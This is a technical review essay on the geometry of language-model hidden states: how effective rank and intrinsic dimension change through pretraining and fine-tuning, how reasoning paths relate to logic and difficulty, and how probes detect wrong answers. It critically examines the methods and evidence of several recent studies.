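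Part of the rise in dimension may be unavoidable when researchers represent each text by its last token. Texts that end in the same token start from the same point, apart from any information about position, until attention to earlier tokens separates them. The later fall is more informative, because nothing in the architecture forces it. It is consistent with the model discarding details of the input that do not affect its prediction, but the dimension alone cannot confirm this.

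The states of all the tokens in a single text also form a cloud. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the dimension of this cloud and finds that it tends to be higher for texts that the model predicts poorly. The dimension of a cloud with one state per text is a different quantity and need not rise and fall with this one.

Intrinsic dimension can be closely related to the number of active features. Suppose that each hidden state is a sum of ten features whose strengths vary independently, and that neighbouring states use the same ten. Changing the strengths moves the state in ten independent directions, so the cloud is locally ten-dimensional, even if the model has thousands of features. A peak in dimension could therefore mean that more features are active at once, that the same features vary more independently of one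 another, or that features that had been fixed have begun to vary. Counting the active features of an SAE at each layer, and measuring how independently their strengths vary, could distinguish these explanations.

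## What does the shape reveal about training?

Researchers usually monitor training through the loss, the average surprisal of the next token. It tends to fall smoothly, even when particular abilities appear late and suddenly. Because the loss is an average, it can fall by the same amount whether a model improves at common phrases or at rare facts.

Models with the same loss can also differ internally. In *Spectral Lens*, Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026) trained small language models with different batch sizes (the amount of text used for each weight update) and compared them at the same loss. The final-layer states varied mainly along a few directions in some models and more evenly across directions in others. In a control, runs that differed only in their random seed were much more alike than runs with different batch sizes.

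### Measuring how evenly the states spread

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed this spread through training with two measures. At each checkpoint, they gave the model 15,000 web texts and recorded the final-layer state of each text's last token. PCA then gives the variance of these states along each principal direction. If pᵢ is the share of the total variance along direction i, the effective rank, or RankMe, is

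RankMe = exp( −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

The second measure, alphaReQ, is the rate α at which the variances decay when we list them from largest to smallest, assuming that the i-th variance is proportional to 1/iᵅ. With four directions, the two measures behave as follows:

| Variances | alphaReQ | RankMe |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 | 1 | 3.46 |
| 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 | 2 | 2.43 |

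Some versions of RankMe use standard deviations instead of variances, which would raise the last value from 2.43 to 3.46. We therefore can't compare values from different papers without checking which formula each one uses. Like PCA, RankMe counts straight directions, so its value can exceed the intrinsic dimension of a curved cloud of points.

RankMe can fall without any direction shrinking. If a cloud varies equally along 100 directions, its RankMe is 100. Adding one direction with as much variance as all the others combined lowers RankMe to 20, although the original 100 directions vary as much as before.

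### Collapse, expansion, compression

Li and colleagues studied two families of open models, OLMo-2 (1 and 7 billion parameters) and Pythia (160 million to 12 billion). During training, the loss fell almost steadily, but RankMe fell, rose and fell again.

Representations first collapse rapidly onto a few directions, in a phase Li and colleagues call "warmup". This happens while the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, rises to its full value. After 1,000 updates, OLMo-2 7B wrote very repetitive text, including one continuation made up almost entirely of the word "dark". In the "entropy-seeking" phase that follows, RankMe grows two- to threefold. In the "compression-seeking" phase, variance again concentrates in the leading directions.

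The pattern also appeared in intermediate layers, and it did not depend on the number, length or source of the texts. But the third phase may not be the last, because OLMo-2 7B showed signs of further expansion and compression late in training.

*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) partly confirms the sequence. It measures how the tokens within a single document spread, using a different formula for the effective number of directions. In Pythia-1.4B, this number also dropped, recovered and fell again late in training. But the earlier study by Li and colleagues used the same model, so we still need a test on a model trained independently.

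Song and colleagues also compared eight trained models from five families with 156 untrained networks. In the later layers of the trained models, a document's tokens typically varied along about 117 effective directions, although the hidden states had between 1,536 and 5,120 coordinates. Most of the untrained networks drifted towards either very few directions or something close to noise, depending on the scale of their random weights. Training therefore seems to bring different models to a similar shape.

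The initial collapse may depend on where training starts. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) compares two models trained on time series. The model that started from random weights collapsed to a low effective rank in nearly all layers. The other had already learned language, and its average rank fell only moderately, while rank rose in the middle layers. This suggests that the collapse is part of moving from random states to organised ones, and that a rising learning rate may not be enough to cause it.

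### What the models learn in each phase

Li and colleagues compared the phases with a simple form of memorisation. An ∞-gram model finds the longest ending of the current text that also occurs in the training data, then predicts whatever most often followed it there. In the test questions, this ending was at most four tokens long 72% of the time, so the ∞-gram model mostly reflects short phrases. Agreement between its probabilities and those of the Pythia models rose during the expansion, peaked near the end, and then levelled off or fell slightly.

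Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, rose during both the expansion and compression phases. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose suddenly, mostly during compression. Li and colleagues conclude that models learn short phrases while their states expand and learn to use longer contexts while the states compress.

The scoring could also explain why TriviaQA improved later. Partial knowledge is enough to improve a multiple-choice score, but on TriviaQA the model has to produce the answer itself. If an answer has four tokens and the model gets each one right with probability 0.5, it gets the whole answer right 6% of the time. At 0.9, it gets the whole answer right 66% of the time. A gradual improvement in knowledge could therefore look like a sudden new ability. Varying the context length while keeping the question type the same would better test the link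 with long contexts.

### An explanation from a simplified model

To explain the phases, Li and colleagues analysed a model with only two matrices. The first turns each input into a short hidden state, and the second, like an unembedding matrix, turns that state into a score for each class. The classes stand for next tokens, and some are much more frequent than others.

During training, the model first separates the frequent classes. Its hidden states then spread out as its predictions for these classes become more confident, which raises RankMe. Finally, the rare classes separate. The hidden state has too few dimensions for them to have their own directions, so the model reuses existing ones, especially the dominant one, and RankMe falls.

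This compression did not occur when all the classes were equally frequent, when the hidden state had three dimensions (enough to place four classes equally far apart), or when the researchers replaced the usual loss with squared error. Real language models meet the conditions for compression, because word frequencies are very uneven and the vocabulary size is much larger than the number of dimensions in the hidden state.

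The accompanying proof shows that each direction's strength grows in proportion to its current value. This causes compression only if the dominant direction grows by a larger percentage than the others. If strengths of 2 and 1 both grow by 10%, to 2.2 and 1.1, RankMe stays the same. Whether the dominant direction grows by a larger percentage depends on which prediction errors remain. It did in the simulation, but the proof does not establish that it will in a transformer. Li and colleagues also assume that learning from one text does not affect predictions for another, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

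### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

After this initial training, or pretraining, developers usually train a model further to follow instructions and solve problems. Li and colleagues measured RankMe through three such stages in the training of Tülu 3.1, a model built on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Stage | Training signal | RankMe | Proposed consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Instructions with example responses | Rises | Better fit to similar data, less robustness elsewhere |
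| Direct preference optimisation | Pairs of preferred and rejected responses | Rises | The same |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Rewards for answers that pass an automatic check | Falls | More reliable but less varied answers |

Li and colleagues tested robustness in a separate experiment. They fine-tuned copies of OLMo-2 1B from various points in its pretraining on Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations. Copies with more pretraining had a lower loss on held-out conversations from the same collection. For AlpacaFarm, a different set of instructions, Li and colleagues report in the main text that the loss increased with more pretraining, but in an appendix caption they say it levelled off or became slightly worse.

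Li and colleagues also fine-tuned copies on AlpacaFarm and had another language model judge which version better answered instructions similar to AlpacaFarm's. The Anthropic-HH version won 14% of these comparisons with less pretraining and 9% with more. The researchers interpret this drop as evidence that models with more pretraining are more sensitive to the choice of fine-tuning data. However, the later Anthropic-HH versions performed about as well as the final one in direct comparisons, so the win rate may have fallen because the AlpacaFarm versions improved more.

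Both tests vary the amount of pretraining, which changes much else about a model, so neither isolates the effect of rank. To test whether the expansion during fine-tuning reduces robustness, researchers would have to limit the expansion while keeping the pretrained model and the fine-tuning data the same.

The evidence on diversity uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. For example, a model might solve one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 1%. With 256 attempts, it will almost certainly solve the first and has a 92% chance of solving the second. If reinforcement learning changes the two rates to 90% and 0.01%, a single attempt succeeds more often on average, but the chance of solving the second problem in 256 attempts falls to about 3%. Li and colleagues found this kind of trade-off on competition mathematics. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement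 learning, the model did better than before with 16 attempts but worse with 256.

It is less clear that the lower rank explains the loss of diversity. RankMe measures how much hidden states differ between texts, while pass@256 depends on how much the answers to a single question differ. A model could have very different hidden states for each of 15,000 questions and still answer each question the same way every time.

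*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) measures the variety of outputs more directly, through the entropy of the next-token probabilities. Early in reinforcement learning, a model fine-tuned for 5.8 passes through its data had less than a quarter of the entropy of one fine-tuned for a single pass. If fine-tuning raises the rank and a higher rank supports exploration, as Li and colleagues suggest, we would expect longer fine-tuning to increase entropy. The study did not measure rank, so it does not refute their account, but it suggests that rank is a poor substitute for measuring the outputs themselves.

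### Following features through the checkpoints

Researchers can compare RankMe across checkpoints without matching features, but it does not identify which concepts a model has learned. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) used an SAE to look for concepts such as "Newton's Laws Applications" in 25 checkpoints of Pythia-12B. They trained the SAE on the final checkpoint, labelled its features automatically, and then applied it to the earlier checkpoints, using about 26,000 exam questions.

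Fewer than 3% of the concepts were active during the first 1,000 updates. The share then rose in jumps, fell by 32 percentage points between 20,000 and 30,000 updates, rose by 56 points over the next 10,000, and exceeded 99% at the end. Concepts from physics and mathematics were active from the first updates, while those from history, biology and chemistry did not appear until about 10,000 updates.

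The early physics features show a weakness of this method. After one or two updates the weights are still almost random, so an active feature cannot mean that the model has learned physics. When the features suddenly fall, the model may have temporarily lost these concepts, or it may have kept them while their directions moved away from those in the final checkpoint. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases using an SAE trained only on the final checkpoint, nor can they use it to find a concept that existed only earlier.

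In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Wang and colleagues address the matching problem by training one SAE per checkpoint, each starting from the weights of the previous one. Feature 50 in one SAE then usually develops from feature 50 in the SAE before it. In Pythia-410M, features for single tokens existed from the start, while features for broader concepts formed gradually. Their directions kept moving after their meanings became recognisable, and settled only late in training. If Pythia-12B behaves similarly, moving directions could explain part of the sudden fall.

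*Crosscoding Through Time* fits one list of features to two or three checkpoints at once, which separates the features the checkpoints share from those specific to one. This works less well for checkpoints that are far apart in training, where more of the listed features never become active.

The share of active concepts in *The Birth of Knowledge* may partly measure the geometry of the hidden states. The SAE allows only one active feature per text. If the hidden states for all the questions point in nearly the same direction, as they might after the initial collapse, the same few features will be active for almost every question, and few concepts will appear active regardless of what the model has learned. Reporting RankMe for the same questions would help researchers tell whether few concepts appear active because the model hasn't learned them or because its hidden states point in similar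 directions.

### Do the phases produce the abilities?

Li and colleagues call their findings "primarily correlational", and the fact that geometry and abilities change at the same time is weak evidence that one causes the other. The Pythia models, on which they measured memorisation, were all trained on the same data in the same order. If the data order or the learning-rate schedule affected both geometry and abilities, the two would change together in all of these models.

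Across checkpoints, SciQ accuracy correlated negatively with RankMe, between −0.62 and −0.89 depending on the model. But accuracy also improved during the expansion, when RankMe was rising, so better answers don't generally require a lower rank. The overall correlation also depends partly on how many checkpoints come from each phase.

Li and colleagues also removed the ten directions with the most variance from the hidden states of finished models. SciQ accuracy hardly changed, going from 83.8% to 84.9% in Pythia-1B, for example. When they kept only those ten directions, accuracy fell to 22.5%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The variance that accumulates in the leading directions during compression is thus mostly unnecessary for this task. It might still matter for TriviaQA, which they did not test in this way.

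*Invariance before structure* (2026) separates the phases more clearly, using a control in a much smaller network. It trained 500 units to predict the next step of a sequence. The network's error fell steadily while its states first expanded and then compressed. The expansion occurred even without the task, but the compression appeared only when the network learned the sequence's structure over time. This supports a link between compression and learning, though the compression could be a result of learning rather than a cause.

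A geometric measure can help with forecasting even if it is not a cause. Liu and colleagues found that models with a slower decay among their smaller variances early in training needed fewer tokens to reach a target loss. Within each architecture, this measure ranked the batch sizes almost perfectly, with an average rank correlation of 0.97 in 12-layer models and 0.95 in larger ones. However, the larger models had at most four batch sizes, and a random ordering of four items is correct one time in 24. In a test on 36-layer models, the forecast worked well only in the deepest layer measured.

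Their method could also help test whether compression produces the ability to answer TriviaQA questions. Batch size changes the spread of the hidden states even when the loss is the same, so researchers could train models with different batch sizes and compare their scores at equal loss. If the more compressed models answered no more questions correctly, compression would be unlikely to produce the ability. If they did better, researchers would still have to rule out other effects of batch size, for example by keeping the batch size fixed and adding a penalty that prevents RankMe from falling.

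## Does the path of a reasoning text follow its logic?

Language models often solve a problem by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Taking one hidden state per step gives a coarse token path. If a model represents a text's argument as well as its vocabulary, two texts that make the same argument about different subjects might follow similar paths. Zhou and colleagues built a dataset to test this.

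### One deduction, eighty texts

GPT-5 first wrote 30 abstract deductions of 8 to 16 steps in logical symbols. One includes the rules "A implies B" and "B implies C" and the fact A, and derives B and then C. It then rewrote each deduction for 20 topics in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. In the weather version, moisture over a city leads to thunderclouds, which lead to heavy rain. In the finance version, a firm with a high interest coverage ratio is considered able to pay its interest, so the bank approves a loan.

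The models read these texts but did not write them, so the experiment is about how a model represents an argument it is given. Zhou and colleagues say explicitly that their framework does not cover generation.

They took one vector per step from the final layer and compared pairs of texts by position, displacement and Menger curvature. They averaged the cosine similarity for positions and displacements, and correlated the two series of values for curvature. The table gives the results for Qwen3 0.6B, with the values after shuffling the steps in brackets.

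| Texts that share | Position | Displacement | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same logic | 0.26 (0.30) | 0.17 (0.02) | 0.53 (0.02) |
| The same topic | 0.30 (0.33) | 0.07 (0.02) | 0.11 (0.03) |
| The same language | 0.85 (0.81) | 0.08 (0.04) | 0.13 (0.04) |

Five other models from the Qwen and LLaMA families, with up to 8 billion parameters, gave a similar pattern in the original order.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that topic and language dominate the positions, while logic dominates the displacements and the curvature. For positions, the evidence is much stronger for language than for topic, which scores only 0.04 above logic. The topic and logic scores may both come mostly from language, because about a quarter of the pairs with the same topic also share a language, as do about a quarter of the pairs with the same logic. If those same-language pairs scored 0.85 and all the others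 zero, both averages would already be about 0.2.

Displacements group weakly by logic. A cosine of 0.17 corresponds to an angle of about 80 degrees, so most of each displacement is specific to its text. The result for curvature is much clearer.

### What subtraction removes

A simple feature model would produce the same reversal. Suppose the state at step t is y(t) = a + s(t), where a represents the language and topic and is constant within a text, and s(t) represents the kind of sentence at step t. Let a have length 3 and s(t) length 1, and let unrelated parts be perpendicular. The position similarity is then 9/10 for two texts with the same a but different kinds of sentence, and 1/10 for two texts with different a but the same kinds of sentence. Subtracting one state from the next to get the displacement cancels a, so the displacement similarity is 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second.

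On this account, displacements matter only because subtracting each state from the next removes whatever stays constant through a text. Subtracting the text's average state from each of its states would also remove it, without measuring any movement. If texts then grouped by logic as strongly as they do with displacements, the path's velocity would not be needed to explain the grouping.

It is also unclear whether s(t) represents logic or wording. GPT-5 had instructions to keep the number of steps, their order and their dependencies, but the published examples also share sentence forms. In both the weather and the finance texts, step 1 has the form "If …, then …", step 3 begins "For any …", and step 4 is a plain fact. Later steps cite the same numbers, as in "from [1] and [5]", in German as well as English. A model that only distinguished conditional sentences from facts and conclusions would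 produce similar displacements, even if it did not represent why the conclusion follows.

Sentence length follows the template too. In English, step 3 has 15 words in the weather version and 17 in the finance version, while step 4 has 7 and 6. An average over fewer tokens is noisier. If the token states vary independently around a typical value, their average is about 1.5 times as noisy for a 7-word sentence as for a 15-word one. Menger curvature depends on the distances between states, so a shared pattern of long and short sentences could make the curvature of two texts rise and fall together.

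The comparison across topics and languages rules out shared vocabulary as the main explanation, but it doesn't control for sentence form or length.

### A shuffle that breaks two things at once

Zhou and colleagues present a shuffling test as further evidence that a text's path follows its logic. They shuffled the steps of each text at random and ran the result through Qwen3 0.6B. Position similarity hardly changed, but between texts with the same logic, displacement similarity fell from 0.17 to 0.02 and curvature similarity from 0.53 to 0.02.

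The test shows that order matters and that the original similarity does not simply come from how the tokens are averaged. But shuffling the steps breaks the template as well as the logic. If each text gets its own random order, the third step may be a conditional in the weather version and a conclusion in the finance version. The displacements would then stop matching even if the model represented only sentence types.

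Shuffling the sentences in the same way across all 80 versions of a deduction would help show whether the similarity comes from the logic or the template. The sentence types and lengths would still line up, but conclusions would come before their premises. If the similarity remained, the template would be enough to explain it. Researchers could also change one fact so that the conclusion no longer follows but the wording stays almost the same, or express a valid deduction in different sentence forms. Zhou and colleagues ran none of these controls, so their results are compatible with either explanation.

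### A smooth curve that nobody can test

In the theoretical part of the paper, each state represents the whole text up to that step, and Zhou and colleagues call the path through these states a "context cumulative flow". In the similarity experiments, they average the states of only the tokens in each step. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory*, a later paper on detecting wrong answers, describes their method the same way. Successive averages have no tokens in common, so averaging over a growing text cannot explain the values in the table. Attention still brings information from earlier steps into each token's state.

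Averaging might explain why the paths look smooth. In an average of all the states so far, each new state changes the result less than the one before. For unrelated states of equal length, adding the tenth moves the average only about a seventh as far as adding the second, and the path of the average turns by 90 degrees at each step, compared with 120 degrees for the path through the individual states. Zhou and colleagues report that isolated states look random while cumulative ones form a structured flow, and that step lengths show no abrupt jumps in six answers to one mathematics problem. If they averaged over the whole prefix in those cases, some of this smoothness would come from the averaging.

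The paper also assumes that the states are samples from an underlying smooth curve. This assumption can't be false, because a smooth curve can pass through any finite series of points. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a rigorous test is impossible, and they construct one such curve by fading in the tokens gradually. Their proof of smoothness covers only stretches where the set of fully included tokens stays the same, so the curve may not be smooth where a token joins that set.

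They then describe logic as controlling the velocity along the curve, based on the mathematical fact that the velocity between two states adds up to the displacement between them. That holds for any smooth curve through any text, even a nonsensical one, so it is not evidence about logic. The measurements in the table use only the separate states and the differences between them, not the curve.

### Longer answers look less direct

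When models write their own chains of thought, the length varies with the problem. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* shows that this can seriously distort the measured path. The study used 500 problems each from competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability (SAT), where the task is to decide whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. It compared six models trained for reasoning with instruction-tuned baselines from the same families, such as QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

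To measure difficulty, the researchers recorded how often 32 models solved each problem. They assumed that a model of ability θ solves a problem of difficulty b with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

and chose the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results. A model has a 50% chance on a problem that matches its ability, and about 12% on one that is 2 units harder.

They then recorded a hidden state at every tenth token, in five layers, and calculated each path's directness, which is the distance between its endpoints divided by the length of the path. In programming, the reasoning models' paths were much less direct for harder problems, with a median correlation of −0.73 between difficulty and directness. But harder problems also produce longer texts, and longer paths are less direct even when nothing else about them changes.

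The correction has three steps:

1. For each model and layer, average the directness of each problem over several runs.
2. Fit the line D = β₀ + β₁ log N across the problems, where D is directness and N is the length of the text in tokens. The line gives the directness expected at each length.
3. Subtract the expected value from the actual one, and correlate the remainder with difficulty.

A positive result means that harder problems have more direct paths than their length would suggest. The medians were:

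| Domain | Reasoning models | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Boolean satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

In programming, the correction changed a strong negative correlation into a clear positive one for all six reasoning models, so omitting it would have led to the opposite conclusion.

The effect of reasoning training is clear only in programming. Little of the relationship remains for either group in mathematics, while in SAT it remains for both, so it can't be a sign of reasoning training there. The paper's title is therefore broader than its evidence, although the researchers say the effect depends on the domain.

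Within programming, the pattern is fairly consistent. It appears in all five layers and as early as the first tenth of the text. QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which share a baseline but received different reasoning training, both have corrected correlations of about +0.4. The median was +0.40 for correct answers and +0.10 for incorrect ones.

### How much depends on the correction

The formula for expected directness is questionable because it is a straight line in log N, whereas directness falls in proportion to 1/√N for a random walk and 1/N for unrelated states. Suppose three texts of 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 tokens have a directness of 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01, in proportion to 1/N. A line fitted to these values against log N predicts 0.145, 0.07 and −0.005. The longest text then looks more direct than expected and the middle one less direct, although all three follow the same rule.

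Fitting log D against log N would remove this error for any power of N. The researchers tried this as one of three alternative corrections, and the results for individual models changed a great deal. The models' corrected correlations for directness had almost no rank correlation with those from the main method (−0.003). Grouping problems of similar length instead gave a rank correlation of −0.62 with the main method, so models with stronger effects under one method tended to have weaker effects under the other.

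They report that the gap in programming between reasoning models and baselines remained after all four corrections, though its size varied. They also found that corrected directness had little correlation with length. That is reassuring, but a correlation can miss a pattern like the one in the example, where the shortest and longest texts both lie above the line.

A second measure, the variability of Menger curvature along the path, also distinguished reasoning models from baselines in programming under the main correction. Its median correlation with difficulty was −0.52 for reasoning models and about zero for baselines, so the reasoning models' paths bent more evenly on harder problems. The researchers consider this measure more stable across corrections, but the medians they list for the four methods are −0.50, −0.46, −0.25 and −0.02. The last, apparently from comparing texts of similar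 length, is practically zero.

The groups also differ in ability, most of all in programming. On the study's scale, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B has a programming ability of −0.99 and its baseline −3.28. On a problem that the reasoning model solves half the time, the baseline succeeds about 9% of the time. In mathematics, the two are almost equal, at 1.57 and 1.59, and the geometric difference between the groups is small there too. A model that fails at nearly every programming problem may treat moderately hard and very hard ones alike. The effect could therefore reflect whether a model can solve the problems at all, rather than a change that reasoning training makes to how its representations move. Comparing reasoning models and baselines of equal programming ability would help distinguish these explanations.

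It is also unclear what makes the paths more direct. For a given number of steps, directness rises if the first and last states are further apart or if the steps between them are shorter. The distance between the endpoints depends on only two states out of hundreds or thousands, and shorter steps could mean that the model's states change more slowly. Reporting this distance and the step lengths separately would show whether the path is straighter.

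### Looking for difficulty with probes

The same study used linear probes to predict a problem's difficulty from the hidden state before the model begins to write. The probes worked to some extent, but in programming they did no better on reasoning models than on their baselines. The difference in directness therefore doesn't just reflect how well a probe can predict difficulty.

The researchers removed directions from the hidden states of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B until a probe could hardly predict difficulty. For programming, removing three directions lowered the share of variation in difficulty that the probe explained from 21.5% to 1.2%, but the corrected correlation between directness and difficulty stayed at 0.483. They conclude that the representation of difficulty that the probe could read does not contribute to the geometric effect.

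Removing three directions was very unlikely to change the result, whatever those directions represent. The model's hidden states have 3,584 dimensions, and if the movement is spread evenly over them, removing three directions shortens every distance by about 0.04%. The difference would have been visible only if one of the removed directions dominated the movement.

Steering along the difficulty direction is a better test, because it can change what the model does next. The researchers added a multiple of the direction to every state during reasoning. Adding the same vector to all states leaves the displacements in the steered layer unchanged, so any effect on the path must come from the model's later computation. Across nine steering strengths, they found no consistent change in the corrected correlation between difficulty and directness or in the length of the text, and random directions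 had similar effects. This is evidence that the model does not use this direction to adapt its path to difficulty, though it may represent difficulty in some other way.

Labels for the text were more informative. Three small language models classified each sentence, for example as a change of strategy, an expression of doubt or a check of a result. In the four models trained on outputs from DeepSeek's R1, changes of strategy and expressions of doubt were closely associated with the link between difficulty and corrected directness. In Phi-4-Reasoning, checks of results had the strongest association with that link. These are only correlations, but they suggest that directness may reflect what the model is writing, and that different models can reach a similar value by writing different things.

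### Law, science, code and mathematics

In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) recorded more than 25,000 final-layer paths from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as they answered legal, scientific, programming and mathematical questions in up to 512 tokens. The paper compares the two models across these domains without correcting for length, and the models differ in release as well as size.

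Anderson concludes that the larger model reorganises reasoning differently in each domain. In law, the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance fell from 501 to 274, which Anderson calls "crystallization". The number barely changed in science, from 237 to 235, and stayed at 501 in mathematics. In programming, the clusters became more distinct, and their separation score rose from 0.13 to 0.42. Anderson interprets these clusters as separate problem-solving strategies.

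Anderson calculates these numbers from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so a length correction would not change any of them. The numbers describe how the models represent different questions. The programming clusters, for instance, are groups of prompts, and may reflect similar tasks or wording as easily as strategies the model will use later.

The number of prompts also limits these values. The 164 programming prompts can vary along at most 163 directions, whereas there were 7,473 mathematics prompts. Programming would therefore look more compact than mathematics even if the model represented both in the same way.

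The value 501 is suspicious too, because it appears for law in the small model and for mathematics in both models. Anderson also calculates a "local" dimension from the states within each answer and reports the ratio of the prompt dimension to the local one. Dividing the prompt dimension by this ratio gives a local dimension of 51 in four of the eight conditions. Common code returns 501 or 51 if it stops after 500 or 50 components without reaching 95%. If that happened here, the fall in law could be real and larger than reported, but the unchanged value for mathematics would not show whether the dimension changed.

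The ratio is the result that answer length could distort most. In law it fell from 9.82 to 0.98, which Anderson describes as a tenfold "untangling". But the rise in the local dimension, from 51 to about 280, contributed far more to this change than the fall in the prompt dimension. An answer needs at least 281 states to vary along 280 directions, so the larger model's answers must have been fairly long. If the smaller model's answers were shorter, length alone could produce much of the difference. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* found a similar distortion when it counted components in each path. For reasoning models in programming, the correlation between that count and difficulty fell from +0.65 to +0.18 after the correction for length.

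| Anderson's measure | States used | Would a length correction matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt dimension and clustering | Last prompt token | No, because the model has not yet written anything |
| Ratio of prompt to local dimension | Last prompt token and all states of the answer | Yes, probably a great deal |
| Alignment | First and last states | Possibly, if the 512-token limit cuts off some answers |
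| Coherence | Successive displacements | Probably little |

Alignment measures whether the displacement from the first state to the last has a similar direction in all answers. In law, it rose from 0.72 to 0.94. The prompts told the model to finish with a fixed phrase and the predicted category, so completed answers end in much the same way. Answers that reach the 512-token limit can stop at any point in their reasoning. If the larger model completed more of its legal answers, alignment would rise even if the model reasoned no differently. Comparing only completed answers of similar length would test this.

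Coherence is the average cosine between successive displacements. It was between −0.40 and −0.42 in every domain and both models, and Anderson suggests that this happens because attention and the MLPs push the path in opposite directions. The simpler explanation is that the states of successive tokens are not very similar. Unrelated states would give −0.5, and the formula for slowly changing states gives −0.4 when neighbouring states have a similarity of 0.2. Attention and the MLPs also act within each token's layer path, so opposition between them would not by itself make the token path zigzag.

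Anderson also trained a network to predict the last state of an answer from its first states. A decoder recovered the first token of the model's final answer from the predicted state in 63.6% of legal cases, about 10 percentage points above the baselines. This was scored against the model's own answer, whether right or wrong. Anderson takes the result as a sign that crystallised reasoning is predictable enough to skip the intermediate steps. But it comes from the 8B model, in which legal reasoning had supposedly not crystallised. Anderson leaves the same test on the 70B model for future work.

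## Can the path tell right answers from wrong ones?

If a model's hidden states differ between right and wrong answers, a classifier could use them to flag errors for users without access to the correct answer. Linear probes can do this fairly well on the kind of question they were trained on, but they often fail on a new dataset. Several groups have tried to fix this by using the path of the hidden states instead of a single state.

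### One probe for each kind of question

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, had Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct answer questions from seven datasets. For each dataset, they trained a probe on the model's state at the end of each answer to predict whether the answer was correct. The probes for three datasets of general factual questions also worked on each other's questions. Those for biology and mathematics mostly worked only in their own fields.

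Azizian and colleagues attribute this failure to the angles between the probes' directions. Most pairs had a cosine below 0.5, and pairs with more similar directions transferred better (a correlation of 0.59). Calling the directions "orthogonal" is too strong, because two random directions in the model's 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so even 0.3 would be a large overlap. The correlation accounts for only about a third of the variation in transfer, and it does not show that the angle causes the failure.

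Training a probe on six datasets did not solve the problem of transfer to the seventh, and neither did taking the best weighted sum of the six datasets' directions. However, one probe trained on all seven datasets was only slightly worse than the separate probes. A single direction can therefore work for many tasks if it is trained on examples of each, but it is difficult to find one that works on a task left out of training.

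Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, show that a very simple static method can work well. For each of 50 questions, they took the hidden state after the correct answer and subtracted the average state after the wrong answers. They averaged these differences to get a direction, then scored each new answer by the dot product of its hidden state with that direction. In Gemma-2-2B, the highest-scoring option was correct on 66.5% of questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, compared with 44.4% for the option to which the model gave the highest probability.

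The choice of what to subtract strongly affects accuracy. When Armstrong and colleagues subtracted the state for a question with no answer, accuracy fell to 27.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The resulting direction mostly encodes that some answer is present. Their better direction transferred from ARC-Challenge to related school subjects but not to TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions.

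### Reading every update in order

Damirchi and colleagues give a model a question followed by one candidate answer, and record the displacement that each layer adds at each token. They join these displacements into one sequence, with all the layers for the first token, then all the layers for the second, and so on. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so a 20-token text produces 640 displacements. An LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a memory as it goes, then estimates the probability that the answer is correct.

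After training on ARC-Challenge, the LSTM averaged 79.3% on eight other datasets, compared with 70.5% for a linear probe on the middle layer. The choice of layer explains little of this gap, since the best layer would have raised the probe's average by less than 1 percentage point. The LSTM also averaged higher than the probe after training on each of the other seven training sets, by 0.8 to 11.7 points.

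The LSTM lost some comparisons, a few of them by a wide margin, although Damirchi and colleagues describe its losses as marginal. After training on SocialIQA, a set of questions about people's motives and reactions, the LSTM scored 55.7% on CommonsenseQA, while the probe scored 72.2%.

The order-blind classifier scored 73.2%, but it lacks both the order of the displacements and a record of which layer and token each one came from. A displacement might mean one thing at layer 5 and another at layer 25, so the LSTM's advantage could come from having layer information rather than from following a path. Adding a layer number to each displacement in the order-blind classifier would test this.

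How much it helps to read every token's path, rather than only the final token's, depends on the training data. When trained on ARC-Challenge, an LSTM that read only the final token's path through the layers averaged 73.7% on other datasets, compared with 79.3% for one that read all tokens. When trained on ARC-Easy, a set of easier science questions, the two scored almost the same, with 76.1% for the final token and 76.3% for all tokens.

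### Does the shape of the path matter?

Before training the LSTM, Damirchi and colleagues tried to separate correct from incorrect answers using hand-designed measures such as speed, acceleration, curvature and arc length. They chose the rules for using these measures with knowledge of the correct answers, which should have favoured the measures. Speed worked best, but no measure consistently matched the accuracy of the model's own choices. The results were even less consistent on Qwen2.5-14B.

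These failures make it doubtful that the LSTM detects the shape of a path, meaning its length or bends. Speed and curvature stay the same if we rotate the whole space, but the LSTM takes all 4,096 coordinates of each displacement as input, so it can learn that updates in a particular direction tend to accompany correct answers, much as a probe learns a direction for states. Its success supports using information from many layers and tokens, but is not evidence that correct answers follow paths of a distinctive shape.

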